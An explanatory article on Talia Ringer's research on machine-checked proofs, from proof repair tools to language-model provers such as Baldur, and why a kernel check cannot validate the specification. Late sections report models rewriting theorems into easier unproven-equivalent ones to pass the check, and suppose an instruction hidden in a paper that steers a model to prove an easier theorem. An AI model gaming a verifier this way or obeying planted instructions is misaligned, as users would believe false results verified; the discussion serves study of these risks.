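# Talia Ringer on checking language models with proof assistants

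## What a proof assistant checks, and Ringer's work before language models

Talia Ringer is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who builds tools for writing and maintaining machine-checked proofs. On their homepage, Ringer says the goal is a world where programmers of any skill level can prove that software is free of costly or dangerous bugs, and where mathematicians, including amateurs, can collaborate at very large scale without giving up correctness. Ringer argues that language models, though often wrong, can still be useful for writing proofs because a small trusted program in the proof assistant checks what they write. The design rule behind this argument predates language models.

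A proof assistant is software in which people state theorems and write proofs that a computer checks. Well-known examples are Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025), Lean and Isabelle/HOL. Mathematicians use them to check theorems. Programmers use them for program verification, which means proving that a program behaves correctly on every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Most of Ringer's work has been on program verification in Coq.

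### A function, a theorem and a proof

Ringer's doctoral thesis, *Proof Repair* (2021), introduces the parts of a verified program through a small function called zip, an example Ringer used again in a talk at the TYPES 2024 conference. Zip takes two lists and pairs their elements in order. Given the lists 1, 2, 3, 4 and x, y, z, it returns (1, x), (2, y), (3, z). This version of zip drops the 4 because it has no partner.

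Next comes the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. Ringer's first choice is that zipping two lists of equal length preserves the length:

> For all lists l₁ and l₂, if length(l₁) = length(l₂), then length(zip(l₁, l₂)) = length(l₁).

The proof is by induction on l₁. Every list is either empty or one element followed by a shorter list, its tail. So it is enough to prove the statement for the empty list, and then for a nonempty list, assuming it holds for the tail.

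If l₁ is empty, zip returns the empty list, and both lengths are 0. Otherwise l₁ is an element t₁ in front of a tail r₁, and the induction hypothesis is that the theorem holds for r₁ together with any second list whatever. Now look at l₂. If it is empty, the two lists have different lengths, which contradicts the premise, so there is nothing to prove. If it is an element t₂ in front of a tail r₂, then zip puts the pair (t₁, t₂) in front of zip(r₁, r₂). The tails have equal lengths because the full lists do, and therefore

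> length(zip(l₁, l₂)) = 1 + length(zip(r₁, r₂)) = 1 + length(r₁) = length(l₁),

where the middle step uses the induction hypothesis.

In Coq, people usually write such a proof as a series of commands called tactics, each of which performs one step. The tactic `induction` splits the goal into the empty case and the longer case, `rewrite` applies the induction hypothesis, and `auto` handles routine steps. After each tactic, Coq shows what remains to be proved. The complete list of tactics is called the proof script, and Ringer's is five lines long.

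Coq then compiles the script into a proof term, a much more detailed object in Coq's programming language. Each `induction` in the script becomes an application of the induction principle for lists, and each `rewrite` becomes an application of a rule about equality. In this language, the statement of a theorem is a type, as "whole number" is in ordinary programming, and a proof of the theorem is a term of that type. Finally, the kernel, the small part of Coq that decides whether a proof is valid, checks that the term has the type that the theorem states. If it does, zip is verified with respect to that theorem.

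The qualification matters, because Ringer could have picked a different theorem. The thesis offers a stronger one:

> For all lists l₁ and l₂, length(zip(l₁, l₂)) = min(length(l₁), length(l₂)).

The second theorem implies the first, since the minimum of two equal numbers is that number, but it also covers lists of unequal length. Suppose a programmer changes zip so that it returns the empty list whenever the lengths differ. The new function still satisfies the first theorem but violates the second, which requires three pairs for the lists 1, 2, 3, 4 and x, y, z. Choosing between such statements is, in Ringer's words, "a bit of an art". Even the stronger theorem constrains only the length of the result, so a function that returned the right pairs in reverse order would also satisfy it.

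### The de Bruijn criterion

The kernel checks a proof term the same way wherever the term came from. In *QED at Large*, a survey of large-scale verification, Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020) base their definition of the field on this property, which they call the de Bruijn criterion. A proof assistant meets it if it produces proof objects that a small proof-checking kernel can verify. The survey therefore covers Coq, Isabelle/HOL, HOL Light and Agda, and mostly leaves aside program verifiers such as Dafny and constraint solvers such as Z3.

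Any tool may therefore produce the proof. Tactics already work this way. For example, `auto` is a search procedure, and if a bug made it build a nonsensical term, the kernel would reject the term and the user would only lose some time. A false theorem would get through only if the kernel were faulty or if something else the check takes for granted were wrong, such as the assumption that the theorem is the one people meant. Verification researchers call the components that have to be right the trusted computing base, and the criterion is a way to keep it small while the tools around it grow. The proof tools in Ringer's thesis come to about 15,000 lines of code, but users don't need to trust that code because Coq checks every term the tools produce.

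### What proofs cost

As a doctoral student, Ringer said in a podcast interview (*Talia Ringer*, Building Better Systems) that they would like writing proofs to become as accessible as writing tests, at least for the more critical programs. Ringer had worked as a software engineer at Amazon, where programmers were expected to test their own code, but proofs were far from being such a routine part of programming.

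According to a survey by Ringer and colleagues, the first correctness proofs for seL4, an operating system kernel, took around 20 person-years, and by 2014 the specifications and proof scripts came to 480,000 lines. (An operating system's kernel is its core and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) The survey also reports that CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, originally had about 35,000 lines of Coq. The compiler itself made up 13% of those lines, and the rest were specifications and proofs, between six and seven lines for each line of the compiler.

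People put in this effort because the result was unusually reliable. Csmith, a program that generates tests for compilers, found 79 bugs in the compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert. This is decent evidence that the proofs improved reliability in practice, though only for the verified parts.

Proofs also need more work when the program changes. In 1977 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected that real programs need constant modification, and that there was "no reason to believe" verifying a modified program would be any easier than verifying the original. In the zip example, the first theorem remains true after zip is changed to return the empty list for unequal lengths, but the old script fails. Ringer had to add tactics that separate the equal-length case from the other to make the rest of the script work again. A large project may contain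 hundreds of proofs that break in the same way, and the change that breaks them may come from a library that somebody else maintains.

Experts have this problem too. For the user study REPLica, which the thesis summarizes, Ringer and Alex Sanchez-Stern recorded a month of work by eight intermediate to expert Coq users. When a proof broke, these users went back and changed something above it, such as a specification, 75% of the time, so development and maintenance were hard to tell apart. One expert made a repetitive change to how eleven definitions and lemmas packaged their arguments, then gave up on four of the five lemmas whose proofs broke. Eight people is a small sample, but the complaint is common. Galois, a company that applies proofs to everything from compilers to hardware, also reports that proofs are difficult to maintain as systems change.

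### Symbolic proof repair

Ringer responded with proof repair tools, which examine how a program or data type has changed and use that information to fix the proofs that the change broke. The early tools were symbolic, meaning they followed hand-written rules and used no trained model. A 2018 prototype needed a person to repair one proof first, then tried to extract a patch for the others from that example. It could handle only changes that preserved the overall structure of a definition or theorem.

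Ringer, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences*, went further with a tool called PUMPKIN Pi. It handles changes to data types, provided that the old type A and the new type B are equivalent. This means that there is a function f from A to B and a function g from B to A that undo each other:

> g(f(a)) = a for every a in A, and f(g(b)) = b for every b in B.

Their introductory example is an almost trivial change to Coq's definition of a list. The definition names two constructors, or ways to build a list. The first is the empty list, and the second puts an element in front of another list. Swapping the two constructors gives an equivalent type but breaks proofs by induction, because their cases are then in the wrong order. Editing the script directly is harder than it sounds. Even a short proof with six lines of tactics has 720 possible orderings, and reordering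 alone would not be enough, because the arguments to `induction` must also be swapped.

PUMPKIN Pi therefore works on the proof term, where the structure is explicit, and it does so in three steps:

1. It sets up what the paper calls a configuration. This describes how to build values of each type and how to reason about them by induction, in a form that matches on both sides. For the swapped list, the configuration puts the new constructors back into their old order. The tool can find the configuration by itself for four classes of change, and for others the user writes it.
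2. It expresses the old proof term through the components of the configuration and replaces each component for A with its counterpart for B. The result no longer mentions A, so the programmer can delete the old type. A more obvious method would be to convert values back and forth with f and g, but then the old type would have to stay in the code for good.
3. It translates the new proof term back into a suggested proof script, which people can read and maintain.

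Coq checks each repaired term, so Ringer and colleagues had no practical need to prove that the second step is always correct, and they did not. They let the third step, the translation, produce scripts that might fail, because they found an almost-right script in a natural style easier to work with than a guaranteed one that nobody could read. If the script fails, the checked proof term is still there. This is an application of the de Bruijn criterion, because the check lets a tool's designer trade reliability for usefulness.

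After a swap of the two list constructors, a single PUMPKIN Pi command repaired the entire list module of Coq's standard library. Equivalence also covers changes beyond reordering, such as replacing lists with vectors, which carry their length as part of their type. Vectors of length n are equivalent to lists paired with a proof that their length is n, though not to lists in general. The programmer supplies the facts about lengths, and PUMPKIN Pi does the rest of the repair.

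The paper's eight case studies had mixed results, which Ringer reported candidly. In the most persuasive one, an outside user, an engineer at Galois, was verifying an implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The engineer used PUMPKIN Pi to turn machine-generated definitions into readable ones, proved theorems about those, and carried the proofs back to the originals. The engineer reported that learning the tool took time but proved worthwhile later. Elsewhere the gains were smaller or absent. In one example from the REPLica study, the change swapped two constructors, and the original tactics would have worked anyway. Moving from unary to binary numbers took about as long as doing it by hand, because Ringer had to annotate the proofs with hints that were "formulaic, but tricky to write". Adding a new constructor to a type took longer than the human repair had, and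 the repaired functions ran inefficiently. Ringer carried out most of the case studies and knew the tool better than anyone, so a newcomer would probably have saved less.

PUMPKIN Pi could not handle some changes at all. It starts from an old and a new data type, so it could not handle the altered zip, where the function's behavior changes but the list type stays the same. Other changes involve two types that are not equivalent. Viola, Fan and Ringer (2023), in *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences*, give the example of a queue. The simple way to store a queue is a single list, where elements enter at the front and leave from the back. A faster way uses two lists. Elements enter at the front of the first and leave from the front of the second, and when the second runs out, the program reverses the first list into it. A queue that holds only the element 1 then has two representations,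 because the 1 can be in either list. Both correspond to the same single list, so a function that maps single lists back to pairs can recover only one of them, and the equation g(f(a)) = a fails for the other.

An existing workaround was to allow only one pair of lists for each queue, but that loses the speed that motivated the change. Viola and colleagues extended PUMPKIN Pi so that users can declare when two values count as equal. The two representations of the queue then count as equal, and g(f(a)) only has to equal a in this looser sense. This leaves more to prove, because each function involved has to give equal results for inputs that count as equal. The extended tool automates part of that work, and it handled three case studies, including the queue, that earlier repair tools could not. It still needs an equivalence of some kind and still relies on users to annotate their proofs.

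In the 2020 paper, Ringer and colleagues had already said that they expected the biggest gains from improving the translation of proof terms back into readable scripts. It was hard to predict with hand-written rules which tactics a person would have chosen, and one remedy they proposed was to rank the candidates with TacTok, a machine-learning tool.

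## 2022 to 2023: training models to write proofs, from Passport to Baldur

TacTok is one of several neural tools that write a proof one tactic at a time. A model trained on existing Coq proofs predicts which tactics a person would probably use next. Coq runs each predicted tactic and returns either an error or a new proof state, which consists of the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. The tool searches through these states, abandoning paths that fail or go in circles, until no goals remain or time runs out. It is fine for most predictions to be wrong, because the kernel still checks the finished proof.

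### Passport and the names in a proof

TacTok's model did not receive the names of the functions, variables and types in a proof. *Passport* (Sanchez-Stern, First and colleagues, 2022), which Ringer co-wrote, gives the model these names, encoded in three ways. Names are useful because programmers choose meaningful ones, and because Coq has no built-in data types, so even basic types are identified only by name.

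The simplest is a label for the kind of name (a global definition, a local variable or a constructor), plus a unique tag for each name that occurs at least 200 times in the training data. Local variables called `hd` and `tl`, for example, nearly always stand for the head and tail of a list.

Passport also splits names into pieces, so that `posnatMult` might become `pos`, `nat` and `Mult`. This helps with names that are rare but related to common ones. For example, Coq's library calls addition on the real numbers `Rplus` and addition on the natural numbers `plus`, and a short proof about one sometimes works for the other unchanged.

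Finally, Passport encodes the path to the file or module that defines a name. The logical operators "and", "not" and "if and only if" all come from the module `Coq.Init.Logic`. A goal with many names from that module is a good candidate for `intuition`, a tactic that breaks down logical statements.

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues tested Passport on CoqGym, a benchmark of 124 open-source Coq projects. They trained on 97 projects with 57,719 theorems, tested on 26 others with 10,782 theorems, and left out one project because of Coq errors. Passport had ten minutes for each theorem. No test project appeared in the training data, so the test resembles using the tool on a new project.

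Adding names to three existing models raised the number of theorems each one proved by 14%, 29% and 33%. The three improved models together proved 38% more theorems than the three originals together. Two larger figures for Passport, 45% and 64%, come from other comparisons in the same paper:

- The 45% compares all six models, old and new, with the three old ones. The six proved 1,820 theorems between them, and the three proved 1,259.
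- The 64% pools several versions of Passport, each with different kinds of names, and compares them with a single smaller model that had no names.

Both figures compare a larger group of models with a smaller one, and adding models by itself raises the number of theorems proved. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues measured this effect by training one model 20 times with identical code and data. Each copy proved between 1,256 and 1,294 theorems, but the 20 copies together proved 1,564, 22% more than the average copy. The 38% is a better measure of what the names contributed because it compares three models with three.

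The 20 runs also point to a drawback of neural tools that symbolic tools such as PUMPKIN Pi don't have. Retraining Passport after any change took about two days, and the team spent months tracing why identical training runs gave different results.

### A tool for users and a dataset of repairs

Some other Coq tools of the time had higher success rates than Passport. In *Proofster*, Agrawal, First and colleagues list 12.7% for Passport, 19.2% for Proverbot9001 and 21.7% for Diva, which combines many models. Their concern was that hardly any of these tools had an interface a working programmer could use. Proofster, which Ringer helped to build, is a web page where the user enters a theorem and Proverbot9001 tries to prove it. If the search fails, Proofster displays the tree of tactics it tried, and the user can give it a hint.

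In Agrawal and colleagues' example, Proofster tries to prove a theorem about a property that holds for every pair formed by zipping two lists. Its search tries induction on the lists and fails. The user sees this in the search tree and suggests induction on the assumption that relates the lists, and Proofster completes the proof. The researchers planned to evaluate the tool with developers and in a graduate class, but published it before doing so.

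These tools write new proofs, whereas Ringer's symbolic tools had repaired old ones after a change. Training a model to repair proofs requires examples of real repairs. *Proof Repair Infrastructure for Supervised Models* (Reichel, Henderson and colleagues, 2023), again co-written by Ringer, described PRISM, a dataset that the team was extracting from the version histories of open-source Coq projects. It matches the old and new versions of definitions and proofs across each change. The work exposed many gaps in the existing infrastructure. The first public sample, *PRISM Proof Repair Dataset* (2023), held about 200 unique changes, far fewer than the 57,719 theorems in Passport's training set. Ringer later advised Reichel's master's thesis on neural proof repair in Coq, *Neural approaches to theorem search & proof repair* (2024).

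### Baldur: writing the whole proof at once

*Baldur* (First, Rabe and colleagues, 2023) dropped the search. The team, which included Ringer, trained a large language model to write a complete proof from the statement of a theorem, an approach called whole-proof generation.

Generating whole proofs was partly a practical choice, because step-by-step search needs constant exchanges between the model, which runs on specialized chips, and the proof assistant, which runs on ordinary processors. Large language models were too expensive to query that often. If the model writes whole proofs, one set of machines can generate candidates and another can check them later.

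First and colleagues started from Minerva, a language model that Google had trained on mathematical text, in versions with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further, on proofs from a dataset called PISA. PISA contains about 183,000 theorems from the library of Isabelle/HOL and from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large public collection that covers both mathematics and verified software. They set aside 6,336 theorems for testing. For each of these, Baldur works as follows:

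1. The model receives the statement of the theorem. In some experiments it also receives the lines just before the theorem in the same file, including earlier theorems, their proofs and any comments, up to the limit of what fits.
2. The model writes a fixed number of candidate proofs, usually 16 or 64. The sampling is partly random, so the candidates differ.
3. Isabelle loads the theorem's original surroundings, with a candidate in place of the human proof, and checks it. Each step of the proof has ten seconds to finish.
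4. If Isabelle accepts any of the candidates, the theorem counts as proved.

In the third step, First and colleagues discarded every candidate that contained `sorry` or `oops`, two Isabelle keywords that let a user skip a proof. Such a candidate could otherwise pass the check without proving anything.

One of their examples is about a function f with f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. For any function g and any set A, the theorem states that

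> f(Σ g(a)) = Σ f(g(a)),

where both sums run over the elements a of A. For a finite set, the proof is by induction on the set. If A is empty, both sums are 0, and the claim is that f(0) = 0. Adding an element b to A adds g(b) to the sum on the left, and the rule for f(x + y) splits this off as f(g(b)), which is exactly what the sum on the right gains. Isabelle defines the sum over an infinite set as 0, so the infinite case again needs only f(0) = 0.

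The human-written proof treats the finite and infinite cases separately and takes more than a dozen lines. Baldur's two-line proof uses an induction rule from Isabelle's library that covers both cases, then simplifies what is left.

In another attempt at this theorem, Baldur used ordinary induction without first separating the finite case from the infinite one. Isabelle rejected the proof with the error "Unable to figure out induct rule" at line 1. Such messages are written for people, and earlier proof-writing tools couldn't use them. First and colleagues trained a second model that takes the theorem, the failed proof and the error message, and writes a new proof. To get training data, they had the original model attempt each training theorem once, then paired each failed proof and its error message with the correct human proof.

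### What Baldur proved

The main results on PISA were as follows.

| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Sledgehammer, Isabelle's hammer | 25.6% |
| Smaller language model with step-by-step search | 39.0% |
| Baldur 8B, statement only, 16 attempts | 34.8% |
| Baldur 8B, statement only, 16 attempts including repairs | 36.3% |
| Baldur 8B, statement only, 64 attempts | 40.7% |
| Baldur 8B with preceding lines, 64 attempts | 47.5% |
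| Baldur 62B with preceding lines, 64 attempts | 47.9% |
| Thor | 57.0% |
| Thor or Baldur 8B with preceding lines | 65.7% |

With only the statement and 64 attempts, Baldur proved 40.7% of the test theorems, compared with 39.0% for step-by-step search. The gap is too small to mean much, particularly as earlier work on PISA had used a random sample of 3,000 test theorems instead of the full set. But generating 64 proofs took Baldur only about 35 seconds, compared with 216 seconds for search on the same set of chips, not counting the time for checking.

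The preceding lines added nearly seven points, far more than the 0.4 points gained by using a model almost eight times as large, though First and colleagues noted that they had been unable to tune the larger model as carefully. Published figures for Baldur differ slightly because they refer to different model sizes. The paper's headline result is 47.9%, for the larger model. *Fine-tuning and Prompting LLMs for Proof Synthesis and Repair*, an October 2023 poster by First, Ringer and Brun, gives 47.5%, for the smaller one.

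Repair added 1.5 points, from 34.8% to 36.3%. These figures are for the smaller model without the preceding lines, so the gain can't be added to the 47.9%. The comparison is fair in that both versions made about the same number of attempts, with the repair version using half of them for second tries. First and colleagues also trained a repair model that received the failed proof but no error message. With the same amount of computation, it did no better than generating more proofs, so the gain seems to come from the message. The gain was modest, but researchers still use the idea. For example, *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) reports that a small model trained on failed Lean proofs and their error messages repaired proofs better than larger open-source provers.

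### Why Baldur and Thor add up

Thor, an earlier tool by another group, proved more than Baldur did. It combines a 700-million-parameter language model with search and a hammer called Sledgehammer, which passes a goal to automatic theorem provers and turns their answer into a checked proof. The model proposes an intermediate statement, and Sledgehammer tries to prove it.

The percentages in the table imply that 38.8% of the theorems were proved by both tools. Thor alone proved another 18.2%, Baldur alone proved 8.7% (roughly 550 theorems), and neither proved the remaining 34.3%.

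The likely reason is that the two are good at different things. Sledgehammer can pick out the facts that a step needs from a large library, while Baldur has to produce their names from its training or find them in the preceding lines. This may be why Thor did clearly better on mathematics, with 50.5% against 41.9%. But Sledgehammer can't do induction by default, so it fails on the theorem about sums. Baldur can also adapt nearby proofs. First and colleagues looked at five theorems that it had proved only with the help of the preceding lines, and in three of them it had copied and modified a proof from those lines.

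Five examples are too few to be conclusive, and combining any two different provers would probably produce some of the gain. Ten separately fine-tuned versions of Baldur together proved 58.0%, well above any single version, just as the 20 copies of Passport's model had together proved more than any one did alone.

### How much the scores mean

Baldur was credited with proving a theorem only if Isabelle accepted the proof. In the first version of the paper, First and Ringer (2023) and their co-authors contrasted this with automated program repair, where tools often produce a patch that passes the available tests but doesn't do what the programmer wanted. They argued that this cannot happen with proofs because the theorem prover is an "absolute oracle" for whether a proof is correct.

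The scores are weaker evidence of how useful Baldur would have been in practice. People had already written and proved the theorems, so the tests didn't require Baldur to decide what to prove or to handle a false statement. Baldur and Thor together still failed to prove about a third of the theorems.

Some of the test proofs may also have been in the computer code in Minerva's original training data, although that data did not include PISA itself. A memorized proof is still valid, but memorization could mean that Baldur's success rate is lower on new theorems.

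PISA's random split between training and test theorems could have a similar effect, because the training set may include theorems near a test theorem, along with their proofs. First and colleagues thought this split reasonable for a tool that works inside an existing project, but warned that such a tool may do worse on a new one. CoqGym avoids the problem by never dividing a project between training and testing, which is one reason not to compare Passport's 12.7% directly with Baldur's 47.9%.

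These scores are from 2022 and 2023, and later systems such as *Cobblestone* (2024) proved theorems that the earlier tools could not.

### Prompting general models in Coq

Baldur needed a model fine-tuned on proofs. In *Getting More out of Large Language Models for Proofs*, Zhang, First and Ringer (2023) instead tried two general chatbot models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on a Coq project. They took five outputs for each prompt. Without examples or other help, neither model proved any theorems. With six example proofs in the prompt, GPT-4 proved six or seven, depending on how they chose the examples. Proverbot9001, the much smaller search-based tool behind Proofster, proved 23.

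Zhang and colleagues were more interested in the failures, and experts annotated 740 of GPT-4's outputs. Many of the errors came from missing information. In one, the model introduced a variable called R when the name was already taken. In another, it tried to introduce three variables when only one was available. It also cited lemmas that did not exist. About 5% of the outputs contained no proof, only a request for the definitions of terms in the theorem. There were simpler failures too, such as not trying `auto` on a lemma that it would have proved by itself.

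Baldur had avoided some of these problems because it used the proof assistant Isabelle. First and colleagues left proof states out of its training data, arguing that Isabelle proofs are usually written so that people can follow them without seeing each state. They said Coq scripts are hard to follow without running them, and the errors with variable names support this claim.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended giving the model more of what a person has when working in Coq. The model should be able to look up definitions with ordinary Coq commands, see the proof state as it works, and read earlier proofs in the file and lemmas available from other files. It should also get error messages and revise its attempt. They compared a person's work in a proof assistant to a conversation with constant feedback, which a chat model seemed well suited to imitate.

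Zhang and colleagues drew these recommendations from the failures and had not yet tested a system that followed them. The October 2023 poster outlines one, in which GPT-4 chooses at each turn whether to edit the proof, look up a definition, inspect the proof state or search for relevant lemmas. The poster labels it work in progress and gives no success rate. Such a system would restore much of the interaction with the proof assistant that Baldur had removed, but the model would decide when to use it.

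## 2023 to 2024: the case for a mechanical check, and why it does not reach the specification

Ringer, who had worked on both symbolic and neural proof tools, compared the two in a talk at the TYPES 2024 conference. Symbolic tools are dependable, but each handles a narrow class of problems, and widening that class is slow. One extension of proof repair took two and a half years. Neural tools are broad, since a language model will attempt any theorem, but nobody can predict which attempts will succeed.

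Ringer's case for using models anyway rests on the de Bruijn criterion, the rule that any tool may produce a proof as long as a small checker can verify it. A language model can therefore replace a search procedure such as `auto` or a repair tool such as PUMPKIN Pi without users having to trust it more than they trusted those tools.

Ringer attached three conditions to this:

1. The specification is right.
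2. The kernel has no bugs.
3. Nobody has assumed false or contradictory axioms.

An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof, and a single bad one can invalidate every proof that depends on it. Suppose someone adds the axiom 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by a − b, for any two numbers a and b, gives 0 = a − b, so all numbers are equal. The kernel would then accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 5, because every step follows from the axioms.

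People can deal with the kernel and the axioms largely once and for all, but the specification is different for every problem. The same kernel checks every proof, so many experts can examine it, and proof assistants such as Coq can list the axioms a theorem depends on.

Kernels also came up in June 2023, when Ringer moderated the computer science session of a workshop on AI and mathematics. According to the proceedings, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), Avraham Shinnar of IBM Research advised keeping the kernel as small as possible so that people can trust it, and building more expressive layers on top. Ringer asked the speakers whether a proof had ever been easier to write in a proof assistant than on paper. Shinnar said yes, because much of the work is discovering that an earlier definition was wrong and changing it, and a proof assistant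 keeps track of what still holds after the change. So even experts often get their definitions wrong at first, and they find out partly by trying to prove things about them.

Ringer also made the argument to mathematicians in *Proofs and Conversations*, an essay in the October 2024 *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. The philosophers Tanswell and Berg (2025) quote the central passage in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*. Ringer writes that language models are "fundamentally unreliable", but that this does not matter if people use them to generate "formal proofs of theorems we have already stated". Computers can then help at many points "without compromising trust".

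The words "already stated" matter, because they assume that somebody has written down the theorem, and written it correctly, before the model starts.

Ringer's interest in trust has to do with collaboration. They had given a colloquium under the same title that May. Its abstract, in the University of Illinois' *Proofs and Conversations* (2024), proposes using the connection between proofs and software engineering to support collaboration "at a scale never before seen in mathematics". If a kernel checks every contribution, the contributors don't have to know or trust one another, and some could be machines.

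### Why not trust the model itself?

Some of Ringer's research suggests that a model can give mostly right answers without having learned the rule behind them. In *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), Zhang, Tigges, Ringer and colleagues studied functions that process a data structure by calling themselves on its smaller parts. Functions on lists, such as zip, often work this way, and proofs by induction have the same structure.

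One of the tasks was to add one to a binary number. If the number ends in 0, the 0 becomes a 1 and the addition is finished. If it ends in 1, the 1 becomes a 0 and one is added to the digits before it, which is the same problem on a shorter number. For example, 1011 becomes 1100. Half of all binary numbers end in 0 and need no carrying, and only about one in 32 ends in five or more 1s. A method that handled only short carries would therefore score very well on random examples.

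The researchers trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on pairs of inputs and outputs for this task and for listing the contents of trees. The models learned shortcuts and failed on edge cases rare in the training data. In an earlier paper, *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023), the team had reconstructed the shortcuts well enough to predict 91% of the failures on one function. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 also had trouble finding the rule from examples in the prompt, and when they wrote out a computation step by step, they sometimes made wrong steps or failed to stop.

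These models were small or are now outdated, so their failures are of little use for judging what current ones can do. A high score on typical inputs is still weak evidence of how a model handles unusual ones. Ringer's argument doesn't depend on how often models fail, because the kernel checks each proof individually.

### The left leaves of a tree

Ringer's example of a wrong specification in the TYPES talk uses binary trees. Each tree is either a leaf, which holds a number, or a node that joins a left tree and a right tree. In Node(2, Node(3, 4)), the 2 and the 3 are left leaves, and the 4 is a right leaf. A user wants a program that checks whether every left leaf passes some test.

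To prove such a program correct, somebody first has to define "left leaf". Ringer went through three attempts. The rules below are one way to write them down. The first attempt has two rules:

> (a) In a tree that is a single leaf x, x is a left leaf.
>
> (b) If x is a left leaf of L, then x is a left leaf of Node(L, R).

Neither of these rules uses the contents of a right-hand tree, although both sound reasonable. Only the leftmost leaf counts, which in Node(2, Node(3, 4)) is the 2.

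A program that walks down the left side of the tree, tests the leaf at the bottom and ignores the rest also meets this specification. A language model could therefore write a valid proof that the program is correct, and the kernel would accept it. A test case exposes the error. When asked whether all left leaves of Node(2, Node(3, 4)) are even, the program reports that they are, but the user can see that 3 is a left leaf and is odd.

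The obvious fix is to add a rule for the right-hand side:

> (c) If x is a left leaf of R, then x is a left leaf of Node(L, R).

The 3 now counts as a left leaf, but so does the 4. The 4 is a left leaf of the one-leaf tree 4 by rule (a), of Node(3, 4) by rule (c), and of the whole tree by rule (c) again. By the same reasoning, every leaf of every tree is a left leaf. This causes a problem on the same tree if the test is whether a number is less than 4. The user expects the test to pass, because 2 and 3 are both less than 4, but under the specification, it must fail because the 4 also counts.

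The third attempt adds the missing condition that rule (c) applies only when R is not a single leaf. This excludes the 4 and keeps the 3. Rule (a) still counts the only leaf of a one-leaf tree as a left leaf, which the user may or may not want.

A wrong specification can also rule out a good program. Under the first two rules, nobody could prove a program correct if it properly tested both the 2 and the 3, because its answer would sometimes differ from the one the specification requires. A user might spend days blaming the model for not finding a proof.

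Ringer concluded, "There is no oracle for a specification!" An oracle here is something that can always determine whether an answer is right. First and colleagues had called the theorem prover an "absolute oracle" for proofs, but it can compare a program only with the specification it receives. It cannot check that specification against what the user had in mind, because the user's intent is not written down anywhere the prover can read.

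Test cases help because people often know the right answer for one small tree even when they get the general rule wrong. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, the weakness that proofs were supposed to remove. Verification moves some of that weakness from the program to the specification. This is usually still worthwhile, because a specification can be much simpler than the program it describes.

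### Translating theorems by machine

The problem is worse when a model also writes the specification. In autoformalization, a machine translates ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's formal language. Tanswell and Berg quote a June 2024 interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao imagined explaining a proof to a language model while it formalized the argument in Lean. If everything checked out, the model would offer to submit the paper to a journal.

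This could go wrong with Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the model writes "odd numbers" in place of "primes", the new statement is easy to prove, because any even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1, which are both odd. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, and the user believes that the computer has verified Goldbach's conjecture.

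In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues tested how well a model called Codex could translate mathematics into Isabelle/HOL, according to Quanta Magazine's *To Teach Computers Math, Researchers Merge AI Approaches*. They gave it two example translations, then nearly 4,000 statements from high school mathematics competitions. It translated just under 30% correctly, which impressed the researchers because it had so little guidance. When it failed, it often made up a name for a term such as "prime number" instead of using Isabelle's name.

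Invented names are a fairly harmless error, because a statement that contains one will usually fail to load or be impossible to prove. A translation that uses real names but changes the meaning is worse. The formal language may also lack the right concept, as Jason Rute of IBM Research pointed out to Quanta. Somebody then has to define the concept, and the definition can be wrong in the same way as the definition of a left leaf.

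Translation has improved since then, so the 30% is only of historical interest, but the problem remains. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a January 2026 post to a mailing list on system safety, describes models that rewrite a question into something easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent, and sometimes they aren't. This is one person's observation and doesn't establish how often it happens, but it suggests that such errors are to be expected, because an easier theorem gives the model a better chance of passing the check.

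A translation may be faithful but still poor. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likens AI-written formal models to hastily generated code, because the models can be correct and still be very hard to prove anything about.

### Tanswell and Berg's objection

Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs from language models can never provide proper mathematical justification, however reliable the models become and even if a computer checks the proofs.

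They distinguish being justified in believing a theorem from having the special kind of justification that a proof gives, which requires more than reliability. The Miller-Rabin test, for example, can show that a large number is prime with a probability arbitrarily close to certainty. Mathematicians still don't count the result as a proof, even though a long conventional proof may be more likely to contain a mistake.

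Their first argument against models comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A hypothetical function called quus agrees with addition until the total exceeds some number larger than any total people have used so far. No finite set of correct sums can show whether a model has learned addition or quus. A model might also differ from addition on small numbers, treating 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1389 of a proof, where it treats it as 5.

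People also learn addition from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows that such misunderstandings are rare and easy to correct, whereas models already behave in strange ways. The shortcuts that Ringer and colleagues found in small transformers give this worry some support, because they matched the intended function on common inputs but departed from it on rare ones.

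The second argument is about people who check a model's work. Tanswell and Berg borrow the term "reverse centaur" from the writer Cory Doctorow for an arrangement where the machine does the creative work and a person watches for errors. People are bad at this, and they get worse as errors become rarer. Mathematicians who review a colleague's proof often look at the main ideas and assume the routine parts are correct. But a model can make a mistake in any line, and its fluent style makes the mistake harder to notice.

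A proof assistant seems to address both arguments, because it doesn't get tired and it applies fixed rules. Tanswell and Berg reply that autoformalization has two steps, and that a model carries out the first, the translation. If the proof assistant rejects the result, the original proof may still be fine, since translation can spoil a correct proof in many ways. If it accepts the result, the formal version may be trivial, circular or dependent on an extra axiom. Someone might also hide an instruction in a paper that tells the model to output a proof of an easier theorem. A person would have to check for all this, which brings back the reverse centaur.

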